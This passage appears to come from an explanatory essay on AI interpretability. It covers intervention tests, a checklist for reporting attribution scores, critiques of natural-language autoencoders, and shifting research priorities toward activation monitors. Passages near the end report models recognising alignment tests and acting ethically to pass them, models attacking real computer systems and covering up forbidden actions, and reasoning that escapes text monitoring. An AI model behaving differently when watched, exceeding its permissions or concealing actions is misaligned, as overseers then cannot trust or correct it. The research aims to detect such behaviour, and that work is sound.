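The test works only if the researcher has specified where the model represents each intermediate result. If a different feature supplied the carry, the right-to-left method would also give 93. An answer of 93 therefore rules out some rival explanations but not all. For this reason, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends testing a finding against explicit alternatives and stating the remaining uncertainty.

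The published interventions on Claude 3.5 Haiku support the claim that the model uses two separate paths. They don't establish a complete algorithm, because the attribution graph doesn't predict the exact answer when one path fails.

Correct answers to new sums don't show that the model is using the same algorithm, because it could reach them in another way. To show that it is, the researcher has to repeat the interventions on the same features with the new prompts. The last-digit feature also helps predict the year of a journal volume, which is good evidence that one step recurs in a new context but doesn't establish that the rest of the algorithm does. If the interventions fail on new inputs, the explanation may still be right for the original prompts.

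### A checklist for reporting scores

Even the weakest claim, that a part scores highly, means little if readers don't know how the researcher calculated the score. In July 2026, Sarpong and Commey proposed ten things to report with any set of attribution scores for a model's inputs:

| What to report | Mistake it helps prevent |
|---|---|
| 1. The model, its training and the exact output explained | Comparing scores for different quantities, such as a logit and a probability |
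| 2. The units that receive scores, and how the display groups or transforms them | Comparing tokens with whole words, or reading a score without a sign as support for the answer |
| 3. The baseline | Treating a score as absolute when it depends on a comparison |
| 4. What it means for an input to be absent or altered | Treating Shapley values with different definitions of absence as the same quantity |
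| 5. The path or sampling scheme | Treating different versions of a method as interchangeable |
| 6. The mathematical conditions the scores do and don't meet | Relying on a guarantee the method lacks, such as completeness |
| 7. The amount of computation, the random seeds and the uncertainty | Mistaking sampling noise for a finding |
| 8. The result of a test with random weights or shuffled training labels | Explaining what a model learned with scores that hardly depend on its training |
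| 9. A measure of faithfulness and a measure of stability | Accepting scores because they look sensible |
| 10. Known failures that could affect this case | Overinterpreting the scores, for example by reading a gradient near zero as irrelevance when the output has levelled off |

The entries can be short. For example, the last entry in a sample report on a credit-risk model is that income and the debt-to-income ratio have a correlation of 0.71, so the scores understate their joint effect.

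The checklist also helps when two methods disagree. Sarpong and Commey recommend first checking that both explain the same output and score the same units, then comparing their baselines and definitions of absence, and then measuring the approximation error in each. A researcher should report a substantive disagreement only if all of these match. Otherwise, the methods may be measuring different things.

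The list is a proposal and does not cover circuits. A circuit report would also need to include the corrupted prompts, the activations that replaced the excluded parts, and the rule for choosing the circuit's size. Complete reporting makes a score easier to interpret and reproduce, but the stronger claims still need interventions.

### What an explanation is for

Researchers disagree about how far up this list of claims an explanation needs to go, partly because they want explanations for different purposes.

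Some researchers want to know which algorithm the model actually uses. In 2021, Elhage and colleagues described this aim as reverse-engineering a Transformer's detailed computations, much as a programmer might turn a compiled program back into readable source code. They hoped this would explain current safety problems and help researchers anticipate those of future models. Useful correlations would not be enough for this, because they can break on unfamiliar inputs.

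In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that this aim is more realistic than many researchers believe. Cammarata thinks researchers should study a network's own neurons and circuits instead of first training a second network to separate its features. In preliminary audits of the open model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of "neuron poles" had one main job and about 7% had two related jobs. In 2023, an automated project that Cammarata started at OpenAI had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

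Cammarata presents the essay as a working hypothesis and notes that the percentages depend on what counts as one job. If the estimate is right, it removes an important obstacle, but to get from neuron labels to an algorithm, a researcher would still have to show how the neurons work together. The pseudonymous writer testingthewaters (2026) points out in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that it is also unclear whether the results apply to commercial models whose designs are secret.

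Others judge an explanation by what it lets people predict or change. Google DeepMind's interpretability team adopted this view in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), after giving up complete reverse-engineering as its main goal. The team now measures its work with proxy tasks, whose objective results track progress towards a practical goal. It recommends trying simple methods first, such as prompting a model or reading its written reasoning.

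Anthropic's alignment tests found a misalignment rate of 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but the model had become better at recognising tests and choosing the most ethical action to pass them. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with this recognition from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. They improved the test without fully understanding how the model recognised it.

Proxy tasks can also reveal a failure that internal measures don't detect. The DeepMind team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and improved them on internal measures, such as how accurately they reconstructed activations. It had predicted that classifiers built from the resulting features would work better on unfamiliar data, but this was largely false.

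*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* allows that ambitious reverse-engineering might work with more time. One commenter objected that researchers can rarely predict how a fundamental discovery will become useful, citing Newton and Darwin. The objection has some force, since a team that chooses projects by their results on current tasks may miss discoveries that would help with later ones. But the objection doesn't provide another way to tell whether a long research programme is making progress.

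The two aims can also overlap. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) tested single neurons as practical tools. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search did, though usually less well than trained classifiers. The paper also examined "unlearning" methods, which are meant to make a model forget hazardous knowledge, and found that most of those tested appear to hide it instead. Whether these methods work in practice depends on the mechanism, because hidden knowledge might be recoverable.

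### Identifying without explaining

A different objection applies to tools that translate a model's activations into English. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced a method with two parts, both adapted from the model under study. A verbaliser turns an activation into a short description, and a reconstructor tries to recover the activation from the description alone. Training rewards accurate recovery, which the researchers measure as the fraction of variance explained:

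FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h is the original activation, ĥ is the reconstruction and h̄ is the average activation. A value of 1 means perfect recovery, and 0 means no improvement over always guessing the average. For three Claude models, the value was about 0.6 to 0.8.

In October 2026, Šekrst and Geld argued in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a description can be false even when the reconstructor recovers the activation from it. Suppose the verbaliser always wrote "Paris" for activations that represent London, and "London" for those that represent Paris. The reconstructor could learn this code and recover every activation, although every description would be wrong. The recovery test doesn't require readable text either. The descriptions are in fluent English because the verbaliser first trains on summaries written by Claude,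 and training then penalises it for departing from that style.

Šekrst and Geld think a good test must be independent of the explanation it tests. Their example is the Dallas experiment, which tested the "Texas" step by replacing it with "California". They accept that even this test has limits, because the features belong to a substitute model and the method takes too much work to apply to everything a commercial model does.

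Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that their training doesn't explicitly reward faithful descriptions, and they checked their case studies with other methods. For example, they changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description of an activation from a rhyming poem. Adding the resulting difference to the model's activations made the line end in "mouse" about half the time. They also found descriptions suggesting that Claude Opus 4.6 believed it was being tested. As expected, the more realistic they made the prompts, the less common these descriptions became.

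These checks show that the activations carry relevant information and can affect the output. Šekrst and Geld argue that the checks don't establish what the activations represent. A state that responds to artificial wording or to a benchmark's format could change in the same way as a belief about being tested. Researchers could separate these possibilities by using realistic prompts in a benchmark's format and artificial prompts without that format.

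The tool can still be useful despite this objection. In a benchmark where AI agents had to investigate a deliberately misaligned model, agents with access to the descriptions did better than the baselines. Someone who judges explanations by their results can reasonably count this as a success. But a description that gives an investigator a good lead may still be false. Šekrst and Geld worry that regulators will treat such descriptions as testimony, or treat their absence as proof that nothing is wrong.

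### Anthropic's change of priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team, which produced the attribution graphs of Claude 3.5 Haiku, has also moved towards practical uses. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, published on 3 December 2026, Lindsey (2026) wrote that the team had aimed to understand neural networks fully by dividing them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. Over the previous year, it had shifted towards work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and towards new ways of describing what models do at different levels of abstraction.

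Lindsey argues that it is becoming more urgent to develop monitors that inspect a model's activations directly. Developers often monitor models by reading their outputs and written reasoning, but more of the computation may now happen without appearing in the text. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

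Models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take, so Anthropic needs to investigate why. It also wants to predict how training will affect a model's behaviour, since alignment training often generalises poorly.

These uses need different evidence. A monitor has to predict misbehaviour on inputs its designers haven't seen, but it doesn't have to describe an algorithm. An investigation of one incident has to find what caused the model to act, which requires interventions on that case. It may not need a circuit that explains a whole task. Anticipating the effects of training is closer to the original ambition, because researchers have to know which findings about today's model will still hold after its weights change.
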